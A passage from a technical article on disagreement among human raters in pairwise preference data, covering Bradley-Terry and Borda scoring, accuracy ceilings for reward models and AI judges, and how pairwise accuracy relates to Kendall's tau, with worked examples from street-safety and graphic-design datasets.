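$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(\overline{p^2} - \overline{p}^{\,2}\right) = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

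The variance is zero if all raters have the same tendency, however much they waver, and it grows as their tendencies move apart. (Saravanan and colleagues code the votes as +1 and −1, so in their notation the difference is half a variance.)

In the third row of the table, $\overline{p}$ is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so two raters disagree 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47.1% of the time. When asked twice, people in the larger group contradict themselves 18% of the time and people in the smaller group 32%, which averages 23.6% across all raters. The difference of 23.5 points is twice the variance of *p*, which is 0.6 × 0.28² + 0.4 × 0.42² = 0.1176. About half of the disagreement between raters therefore comes from stable differences between them.

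The result also holds for averages over many pairs, if both rates come from the same mix of pairs. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the difference of 23.5 points would have a margin of error of about six points, which is small enough to be useful. Measuring stable disagreement on individual pairs takes far more comparisons. The researchers' worst-case guarantee requires about 15,000 repeats to classify a single pair correctly with 95% confidence when its true value is 0.1 from the threshold on their scale. They tested their methods only on simulated votes.

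The proof assumes that a rater's two votes are independent once the rater's tendency is fixed. If people remember their first answer and stick to it, they will look too consistent, and the difference will be too large. A delay between the votes reduces this problem. Reversing the order of the items the second time keeps a person who always clicks on the left image from seeming to have a stable taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that took both precautions, in which raters scored pairs of language-model answers on a five-point scale. No repeat score differed from the first by more than one point, but the correlation between different raters' overall scores was only 0.47. This suggests that raters differ in stable ways, although one point is a large difference on a five-point scale.

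Raters may keep disagreeing because they interpret the question differently rather than because their tastes differ. If one visitor always takes "safer" to mean less traffic and another always takes it to mean less crime, both will vote consistently. Researchers can't separate the two causes using repeat votes, so they would have to ask people what they meant or reword the question. Ties also need separate treatment. In the fourth row of the table, the difference is nine points, but nobody prefers B. A "no preference" option would show this directly.

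Few datasets let us compare disagreement between raters with how often one rater gives different answers to the same pair. Pairs rarely repeat in Place Pulse, and almost never for the same visitor. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own questions, so there are no other raters to compare them with.

### Three checks on designers' votes

*TASTE*, the graphic-design dataset, has several votes per pair, but no rater votes on the same pair twice. It tries to infer the kind of disagreement from the pattern of votes alone.

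The researchers recruited ten professional designers and divided them into two panels of five. One panel judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and how well the images followed a written description in color, layout and text. Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each made one image per prompt. The designers compared the four images in pairs, which gives 480 pairs per criterion with five opinions on each. The researchers then converted each designer's votes into a ranking of the four.

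No designer's own votes contain a cycle, perhaps partly because designers stopped comparing once their ranking was settled.

The first check is the average Kendall's tau between two designers' rankings of the same four images. Random rankings would average zero. The second check is the average size of the majority, which can be 60%, 80% or 100% on each pair. Random votes would average 68.75%. (One table in *TASTE* lists 62.5% instead, but that is the chance of a 3–2 split.) The third check is the share of prompts for which the majority votes form a cycle. In a simulation of random raters, this share was 0.211.

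The researchers ran the same checks on rankings of sushi, ratings of films, and a set of AI-generated images in a photographic style, drawing four items and five raters at a time.

| Data | Mean Kendall's tau | Mean majority | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random raters | 0 | 68.8% | 0.211 |
| *TASTE*, color harmony (lowest agreement) | 0.103 | 72.3% | 0.138 |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 73.9% | 0.107 |
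| *TASTE*, overall preference (first panel) | 0.159 | 74.4% | 0.150 |
| Films | 0.216 | 76.4% | 0.146 |
| *TASTE*, text matches description (highest agreement) | 0.224 | 76.7% | 0.062 |
| Photographic-style images | 0.302 | 79.0% | 0.060 |

The designers clearly didn't vote at random, but they agreed only weakly. Tau averaged 0.152 over all nine criteria, which means that two designers ordered 42% of pairs differently. They agreed most about whether the text in an image matched the description, probably because that question comes close to having a right answer.

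The first two checks are less independent than *TASTE* suggests, because both depend only on how many votes are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. A 5–0 vote contributes 1 to the average tau, a 4–1 vote contributes 0.2 and a 3–2 vote contributes −0.2. In *TASTE*, 17.3% of votes are 5–0, 36.1% are 4–1 and 46.6% are 3–2, which gives the average tau of 0.152 above.

Cycles add information. They can arise even if every rater is consistent, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If three designers rank the images A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In *TASTE*, cycles occurred on 84 of 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected from random raters, a rate of 0.211. The observed rate was below 0.211 for all nine criteria, and significantly so for four.

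The authors conclude from this that the panels contain no factions, meaning groups of designers with consistent but incompatible tastes. They argue that factions would raise the rate of cycles above 0.211, so the designers' votes must reflect a weak common order plus individual noise.

Raters can split into factions without producing a cycle in the majority vote. Suppose three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them C, D, A, B. The group of three wins every vote on which the groups disagree, so the majority order is A, B, C, D and there is no cycle. The same is true whenever an odd number of raters forms two factions that each agree internally. The average tau in this example is 0.2 and the average majority is 73.3%, both within the range of the nine criteria.

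In the example, unlike in *TASTE*, two thirds of the votes are 3–2 and none are 4–1, so the real panels can't be split so neatly into factions. But if members sometimes voted against their faction's ranking, there would be some 4–1 votes and an occasional cycle. A low rate of cycles is evidence against random voting and against some arrangements of three or more factions, though it is consistent with two factions.

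A better test would use the designers' identities. If there are two factions, the same designers should side with each other on prompt after prompt. The paper compares the designers with one another and reports one outlier in each panel. On all five criteria in the first panel, the two designers who agreed least included the same person. In the second panel, this was true of another designer on three of the four criteria. Each outlier could be a careless voter or someone with consistently different tastes, and having them vote again on the same pairs would show which.

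### What a single score means when tastes differ

When two groups of raters have different tastes, a single set of Bradley-Terry scores generally can't fit their combined votes, even if a separate set would fit each group's votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this. Training on the combined votes still produces scores, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that these are the scores whose win probabilities come closest to the real shares of votes, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

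*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the votes but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper shows that when hidden context affects the votes, the scores rank items by their Borda counts. An item's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average share of votes it gets against the other items.

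Suppose 60% of raters rank three posters A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Poster A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. With unlimited votes, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Under these scores, A would beat B in 42% of votes, but it actually wins 60%.

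At the best fit, no change to an item's score can raise the log-likelihood, so the item's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual share. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so it must also have a higher actual share.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, random sampling of the pairs, and a score for each item that can be set independently of the others. A reward model doesn't meet the last condition. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model restricted to fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

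The Borda order doesn't always predict votes best. If all three pairs are equally common, the Borda order (B, A, C) agrees with 66.7% of votes, while the order A, B, C agrees with 73.3%. The winner can also change if developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice before training, as many do. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many opponents they beat. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

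The order of two items can also depend on which other items are included. Without C, poster A would beat B by 60% to 40%. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the other two, and collecting more votes would not prevent this.

For Place Pulse, a Borda order has a reasonable meaning. It ranks streets by how often a random visitor would choose them over another random street from the collection. Because the order depends on what else is in the collection, adding many images of highways or slums could reverse the order of two suburban streets.

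We can learn little from a Borda order about how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten points. The average benefit is +1.2, but 80% of the votes favor leaving the grant out. Votes don't record the size of these gains and losses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from such votes. A method can recover it if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every item, which is clearly false here.

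Average benefit may not be the better goal. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally sized groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long or short summaries give a higher average benefit than medium ones, but the Borda count ranks medium ones first. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity, though others might call it a good compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

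### Averages, separate models and predicted splits

A city that wants one map of street safety has to accept some kind of average, but it can choose one other than the Borda count. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training losses implement different voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average benefit, but estimating it requires some information about who cast which vote.

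Another option is to model groups or individuals, as Peng did for designers. This makes more sense for a design tool with regular users than for a public map. It also needs several votes from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one vote per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two votes per person are enough to tell them apart. *TASTE* advises against separate models for its data, on the grounds that there are no factions to find. The cycle rates don't establish that, so it would be safer to train both kinds of model and compare them on held-out votes.

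A third option is to have a single model predict how votes will split. Ordinary reward models do this badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on helpfulness grades combined across raters, and its scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on the better answer. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. They were better able to separate divisive pairs from agreed ones by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer.

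Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model's input did not include which instruction applied to each vote. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted distributions did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. A wide distribution is therefore a sign that an answer divides people. It doesn't show whether they have different tastes, follow different instructions or waver, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count all of these as hidden context.

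## How well can a model score when raters disagree?

Even a model that perfectly predicted how the public would split on every pair would get some individual votes wrong, because it has to pick one winner and some people prefer the other item. The accuracy ceiling is such a model's expected accuracy. An accuracy of 66% may reach the ceiling on one dataset and fall well below it on another, so a score means little without the ceiling, which is easy to miscalculate.

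### The ceiling for single votes

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers A to B. A model that picks A agrees with a random rater with probability *p*, and a model that picks B agrees with probability 1 − *p*. The best possible result on this pair is the larger of the two, and the ceiling is its average over all test pairs:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{mean of } \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

The three street images have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The higher-scoring image wins 62%, 62% and 73% of the votes in the three possible pairs, so a model that ranks the images correctly agrees with only about 66% of votes. It could do better only by using information about who was voting.

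In practice nobody knows *p*, but two votes on each pair are enough to find a range for the ceiling. Let *g* be the share of pairs on which two random raters agree, and let *u* be the distance between *p* and one half. Two raters agree with probability ½ + 2*u*², and the best model agrees with one of them with probability ½ + *u*. Because *u* is at most ½, it is never smaller than 2*u*². The average of *u* also can't exceed the square root of the average of *u*². Together these give

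$$g \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{g - 1/2}{2}}$$

If two people agree on 62.5% of pairs, the highest score a model can reach is between 62.5% and 75%. It is 75% if every pair splits 75 to 25, and 62.5% if a quarter of the pairs are unanimous and people choose at random on the rest. The same formula can be used to calculate the minimum agreement between people from a model's score. The fuller Place Pulse network scored 73.5%, so two visitors would have to agree on at least 61% of pairs, unless the network gained some of its accuracy by learning individual voters' habits.

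Researchers often report a single figure instead of a range by assuming that all items are equally noisy. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning with language models, does this for judgments with three possible answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which under this assumption means that each annotator is right 83.9% of the time. The model's 60.3% agreement with the annotators then becomes 68.9% agreement with the right answers. As a check, the paper predicts how often all three annotators should agree, and the result is close to the observed 59.0%. This check is weaker than it looks, because 71.7% pairwise agreement already forces the three-way figure to be at least 57.5%.

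Disagreement among raters also puts a ceiling on how well a model can predict grades. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports that two people rating the safety of the same street photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. With 7.4 ratings per photograph, the researchers estimated that even a perfect model would have a correlation of only 0.737 with the average ratings. Their own model reached 0.262, about 35% of that ceiling, so noise in the ratings accounts for only part of its weak result. They also note that a ceiling applies to the population that supplied the ratings. Residents of the street might agree with one another more, or less, than the study's participants did.

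### The ceiling for a panel majority

A majority vote is less noisy than a single vote, so the ceiling on a model's score is higher, but small panels often get close pairs wrong. If 60% of people prefer A, then A wins a panel of five when it gets three, four or five votes, which happens with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so a perfect model scores 68% on such pairs. Raising this to 95% would take a panel of about 65 people. For the three street images, five votes per pair raise the ceiling from 66% to 77%.

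*TASTE* proposes two ceilings for its panels of five designers. The first is meant to be the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. *TASTE* calculates it by dividing the majority's votes by five, which gives 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.8 for 4–1, 0.6 for 3–2 and 0.741 on average. The second, 0.767, is the score of a model that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on 3–2 pairs. The researchers' best trained model scored 0.611, which they conclude is 13 points short of a single designer.

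The first calculation counts each designer's own vote when determining the majority, so on a 3–2 pair, three of the five designers automatically agree with a majority they helped create. If we hold out one of those three, the other four are tied at 2–2, so that designer gets half credit. If we hold out one of the other two, the remaining votes are 3–1 against that designer, who gets no credit. The average is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

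| Votes | Share of pairs | Own vote counted | Own vote held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

A single designer predicts the rest of the panel with an accuracy of about 0.60, not 0.74. The trained model would score about 0.58 against the same four-person majorities, which puts it two points behind a designer rather than 13.

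However, 0.60 is not a ceiling, because a model can predict a panel better than one of its members can. 0.767 is not a ceiling either, because a perfect model would beat guessing on 3–2 pairs. If 70% of all designers prefer the same image, 70% of the 3–2 splits will favor it. But even a perfect model would miss some 4–1 and 5–0 majorities, because a panel can by chance vote heavily against the image most designers prefer.

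We can't tell from the vote counts which of these effects is larger. If 47% of pairs split 79 to 21 among all designers and the rest split evenly, panels of five would produce exactly the shares that *TASTE* reports, and a perfect model would score 70%. If designers were instead unanimous on 4% of pairs and split 67 to 33 on the rest, the shares would be the same, but a perfect model would score 81%. These scores are the two extremes if the five designers are like random draws from a larger pool. A model could exceed 81% by learning the habits of these five people, since the same designers supplied the votes for training and testing. It is still sensible to suspect leakage above 78%, as *TASTE* advises, but such a score would not prove it.

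Whatever the exact ceiling, the trained model has plenty of room to improve. It scored 0.611, higher than the nine existing models in the same benchmark, which scored between 0.499 and 0.543. Two details make that score weaker evidence about a ranking. The researchers compared several designs on the same validation pairs, which tends to inflate the best design's score. That design also processes both images together, so it doesn't give each image its own score. Among the designs that score each image separately, the best result was 0.583.

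### Scoring by level of agreement

Like *TASTE*, *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends reporting results separately by how much the human raters agree. When two people give an item opposite labels, even a random third label agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other, since it either matches one of them or disagrees with both. A dataset full of such items can make a useless model look as good as a person. In the paper's comparisons, models seemed to match people better as human agreement rose. But where people agreed almost perfectly with one another, they agreed much less with the models. A model that tracked the majority label would have agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

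Separate results for each group can also mislead, because the raters' votes determine which group a pair belongs to. If 70% of all designers preferred the same image in every pair, and all disagreement were random, panels of five would vote 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 39% and 3–2 on 44%, close to *TASTE*'s shares. The table compares a panel member with an equally good sixth designer from the same population.

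| Votes | Trained model in *TASTE* | Panel member, held out | Imaginary sixth designer | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65% | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 60% | 80% | 67% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| All | 61% | 60% | 63% | 84% |

(The held-out member's target is the majority of the other four, while the other columns use the majority of all five.)

Selecting pairs by the panel's votes makes the sixth designer seem far better than the panel members on 3–2 pairs and far worse on 5–0 pairs. The panel members' agreement is bound to be low on 3–2 pairs, which we picked because they disagreed, and high on 5–0 pairs, which we picked because they all agreed. The selection doesn't constrain an outsider's vote in this way. The trained model's apparent lead over people on contested pairs is therefore about what an ordinary designer from outside the panel would show. In either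 of the two populations that reproduce *TASTE*'s shares exactly, a sixth designer would agree with the panel 61% or 62% of the time overall, about as often as the model does.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in published results on language models that grade software work. They reanalyzed human grades for 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and 124 pieces of code judged for readability. Grades raise the same problem as pairwise votes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

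Earlier studies measured a model's agreement with the median or mean of the human grades, then compared it with how well people agreed with one another. Six people graded how well each commit message explained the reason for the change, and on half of the messages their grades were at least two points apart. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40.

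That comparison is unfair because a median of six grades is steadier than one person's grade. He and colleagues therefore held out each rater in turn and compared that person's grades with the median of the other five. Agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. They then split the panel, so that three raters determined which messages were contested and only the other three were used for the comparison. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of splitting the six raters.

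The code summaries had only three raters each, too few to split. On summaries to which all three gave different grades for content, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out human by 0.43 for both of the programming languages tested. To test this lead, the researchers put one rater in the model's role and counted a summary as contested when the other two disagreed. This human judge also beat the other humans, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since an ordinary rater can match or exceed the model's lead, that lead is not evidence that the model judges better than people.

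When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters one at a time, it still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 on the contested commit messages, although that comparison does not correct for selection. Over all items, the best model from each original study scored below the held-out human on every criterion. The gap was clear on every criterion except readability, though it was small for the reasons given in commit messages.

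Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. They used prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models, which may have lowered their scores. CodeVisionary, a method in which several language-model agents negotiate a grade, scored higher than the held-out human on readability (0.52 against 0.40), and the difference was significant in one of the additional checks.

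The researchers also found the opposite distortion on items where people agreed, because raters who all gave the same grade have an agreement of 1 by construction. When the other five raters' grades determined which commit messages were uncontroversial, the held-out rater's agreement with them was 0.93 on how well a message described the change and 0.76 on how well it explained the reason. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both.

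A similar precaution helps with ceilings. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model on the other. The paper treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of an error, never as superhuman performance. The ceiling estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the two calculations may not match.

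### What is lost when contested pairs are dropped

Some researchers prefer to leave out contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues make a good case for this when a test is meant to compare chatbots' general abilities. They examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. On 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, and the grader always favored complying. On six vague requests where one chatbot asked for clarification, that chatbot lost five times. Such prompts penalize chatbots for their developers' policy choices, so a lower score on them is weak evidence of lower ability.

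Dropping these pairs does more harm when the ranking is of taste. In *TASTE*, it would remove almost half of the data. Many of the dropped pairs would also be no harder than the rest. In the imaginary population where 70% of designers prefer the same image in each pair, all pairs are equally difficult, yet 44% of them split 3–2, and a new round of votes would split a different 44%. Dropping them would raise a perfect model's accuracy from 84% to 94% without any change in the model or the designers. Where pairs do differ in difficulty, the contested ones tend to be between close neighbors in the ranking, so dropping them would leave the finer part of the order untested.

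One compromise is to keep contested items but give them less weight. He and colleagues propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random grading and 1 for a typical human rater. Each item's weight is the average distance between a random grade and the human grades, minus the average distance between the human grades themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5 with all grades equally common, grades of 5, 5 and 5 give a weight of 2, and grades of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Grades of 1, 3 and 5 are further apart than random grades, so that item gets no weight. A model that grades the first two items 4 and 4 scores 0.60.

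For pairwise votes, this weighting greatly reduces the influence of pairs on which raters disagree. With five raters and a random guesser who picks each item half the time, a 4–1 pair counts a fifth as much as a unanimous one, and a 3–2 pair doesn't count at all. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement keeps more information, provided the human accuracies it is compared with come from raters whose votes weren't used to group the pairs.

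### The model as one more rater

Researchers can test whether a model could replace a person on the panel instead of comparing it with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding when a language model may replace human annotators. The procedure was designed for data in which the same people judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, which makes it more useful for crowdsourced votes. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and several human labels for each, then replaces one of the labels with the model's. The test supports the replacement if the mixed panel agrees at least about as well as the all-human panel, and about 100 items are often enough.

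A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. If 70% of raters prefer A on every pair, two raters agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with 70% of raters. This helps if the aim is to predict what others will choose. But the model never picks B, as the other 30% do, so a panel of such models would look unanimous.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares judgments of which of two arguments is more persuasive. Two people agreed on only 56.0% of pairs. When a language model replaced one person, it agreed with the others at least as often as that person had in 84.1% of comparisons. This test is easy to pass when people disagree so much. If all pairs were equally contested, 56% agreement would mean that about 67% of people prefer the same argument in each pair, and a model that always chose that argument would easily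 beat most individuals at agreeing with the others.

An earlier proposal tests whether a model's whole list of choices looks human. Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, asked online workers to compare pairs of photographed objects on 13 qualities, such as how hard, cold or fragile they looked. They treated the choices as independent, so the probability of a list is the product of the vote shares for its choices. They sorted all possible lists from most to least probable and added up the probabilities until they reached the model's list. If the total, *Q*, was above 90%, they judged the model distinguishable from a person.

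If people split 80–20 on one pair and 60–40 on another, the four possible lists have probabilities of 48%, 32%, 12% and 8%. A model that picks the favorite only in the first pair has a *Q* of 48% + 32% = 80%, so it passes. A model that picks the favorite in neither pair has a *Q* of 100% and fails.

The method is sensitive to vote shares of exactly 100%. If all five workers agree on a pair and a model chooses the other item, the model's whole list has a probability of zero, regardless of its other choices. Liu and Okatani therefore asked ten more workers about each unanimous test pair and had them rate their confidence. They counted "not confident" as a 50% chance of making the same choice again, "somewhat confident" as 75% and "very confident" as 100%.

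Three networks trained on majority votes failed the test on three, two and three of the 13 qualities, and a fourth trained on vote shares failed on one. This difference is less informative than it looks, because on a long list of pairs, even a real person who behaved exactly as the method assumes would have a *Q* above 90% one time in ten, and so would fail on 1.3 qualities on average. The clearest failure is on hardness, where all three majority-trained networks had a *Q* of 100%. The fourth network passed on coldness with a *Q* of 0.2%, although it matched the majority's choices more closely than almost any person would.

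### Predicting how the votes will split

If a model predicts the share of people who will choose each item, a contested pair is no longer a problem, because "60%" can be the right answer. The limit on performance is also easier to find than it is for accuracy, where the designers' votes in *TASTE* gave only a range. The best possible Brier score against single votes is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who choose one of the two items. This is half the rate at which two raters disagree. The designers disagreed on 42.4% of pairs, so the best Brier score is 0.212, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers 50%.

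Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary reward models were poor at recognizing split pairs, meaning pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed. They tested whether the models gave the two answers in a split pair closer scores. Their measure was the chance that a split pair had a smaller score gap than a pair raters agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. A language model acting as a judge was no better. In one dataset, it named a winner for 74% of the split pairs and 73% of the agreed pairs. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them were as accurate as the ordinary ones.

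Training on majority votes is an obvious possible cause of the problem, since it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares give smaller score gaps between answers than models trained on majorities. Majority labels also led to worse Brier scores in three of four comparisons on two of their datasets. But shrinking the gaps on all pairs doesn't help to find the divisive ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual vote, which is equivalent to training on vote shares, the predicted chance of the preferred answer on pairs where raters agreed fell from 79% to 67% in one dataset, and detection of divisive pairs did not improve.

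A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A model can also give each answer a spread as well as an average score, but Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise votes alone don't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it meets a low and a high quality threshold. With these labels, accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% for models trained on one dataset, but results on a second benchmark barely changed. An existing reward model or language models supplied the extra labels, so part of the gain may come from those models' knowledge rather than from a better treatment of disagreement.

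More recent language models seem to be less certain where people disagree, at least when they can answer that a question is hard to call. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), people and models compared a court's opinion with the dissent in the same case, and both had that option. The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. These were general-purpose models answering questions about law, so the 2024 result may still hold for reward models.

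In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the share of people who would prefer each of two answers. They compared training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, so both used 50,000 votes. For the single votes, they rewarded the model according to the Brier score, which is best on average when the model predicts the true share, even though the training data contain no vote shares. The single votes worked better. For one of the two models they trained, agreement with the majority was 87.1% with single votes, 83.1% with ten votes per pair, and 77.7% for the untrained model when asked for its confidence. The average squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076 with single votes, 0.097 with ten votes per pair, and 0.126 without training. Up to 0.025 of that error is noise in the test, because each "true"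 share came from only ten votes.

This result would be encouraging for projects like Place Pulse, which have many pairs and hardly any repeated votes. However, the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that a model can learn how a simulated population splits its votes, but real voters may differ from one another in ways the personas did not.

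Another way to represent a split among raters is to train several reward models that rank answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims for a set in which the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. The paper proves that the number of models needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of raters, and halving the error takes about twice as many models. Each model has its own consistent order, but together they can reproduce a cycle in the majority vote, which no single set of scores can fit. Finding a perfectly matched set is computationally hard, and anyone who needs one public ranking must still decide how to combine the different orders.

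## How does accuracy on pairs relate to the quality of the whole ranking?

If a scoring model orders a share *a* of all pairs correctly and the rest incorrectly, its Kendall's tau with the true order is

$$\tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation and points out that the two measures always rank competing models the same way, although tau looks lower. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether answers follow instructions, reports a tau of 0.513 for the language model Gemini-3-Flash, or roughly 76% of pairs in the right order, and 0.133 for a well-known reward model, or roughly 57%.

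The formula holds if the test covers every pair of items, neither ranking has ties, and the labels give the true order. Tests on held-out votes rarely meet all of these conditions.

### Where the formula fails

For the fuller Place Pulse network, the formula would turn an accuracy of 73.5% into a tau of 0.47. But Dubey and colleagues measured that accuracy against single votes, and some of those votes go against the true order. If every vote does so with the same probability *e*, and *A* is the accuracy on votes, the tau with the true order is

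$$\tau = \frac{2A - 1}{1 - 2e}$$

If 25% of votes are wrong, an accuracy of 70% means a tau of 0.8, whereas the simple formula would give 0.4. Like the earlier correction for noise, this one gives too high a result if the model and the voters make mistakes on the same close pairs.

A ranking made by removing contradictory preferences is not the true order either. For *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test from about 94,000 human judgments of answers to questions about videos. The combined preferences contained cycles, so they removed preferences until no cycles remained, which left 45,036 of the original 57,998. A model that disagrees with the resulting ranking may still agree with some of the people whose preferences were dropped.

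The same test shows the effect of ties. Five of the 15 models in one comparison give each answer a number, and their taus are within 0.012 of the formula's predictions. The other ten judge pairs, so each answer's score is its number of wins. Their taus are 0.02 to 0.13 higher than predicted, probably because answers often tie on wins and the two measures treat ties differently. *Ties Matter* (2023) recommends counting a pair as correct if the model orders it correctly or correctly predicts a tie. This measure also works when a model gives every item the same score, which can leave tau undefined.

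Accuracy and tau can also be calculated from different sets of pairs. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (*Rewarding DINO*, 2026) trained a model to score camera images by how much progress a robot has made on a task. On closing a drawer, a task it had not seen in training, the model had an accuracy of 0.51, from which the formula predicts a tau of 0.02, but its tau was 0.47. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs that could come from different attempts and had clearly different true rewards. They calculated tau within each attempt and adjusted it for ties, which are common because the true reward for this task is mostly all or nothing.

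Leaving out whole groups of pairs is more serious. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) calculates accuracy and tau among answers to the same question, then averages over questions. That suits a model that will only choose between answers to one question, but a street map also has to order streets from different cities correctly. For example, two cities might have ten streets each, with every street in the first city safer than every street in the second. A model that orders the streets within each city perfectly but ranks all of the second city's streets above the first's has an average within-city tau of 1. Over all 190 pairs, however, it gets only the 90 within-city pairs right, and its tau is −0.05.

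### Why modest accuracy can go with a good ranking

If 60% of people think street A looks safer than street B, a single vote favors A 60% of the time, but a majority of 100 votes favors A about 97% of the time. A ranking doesn't need 100 votes on every pair, because votes comparing a street with other streets also help determine its position.

Suppose every pair of streets gets one vote, and each vote has a 60% chance of matching the true order. Sorting the streets by their number of wins then gives approximately these results:

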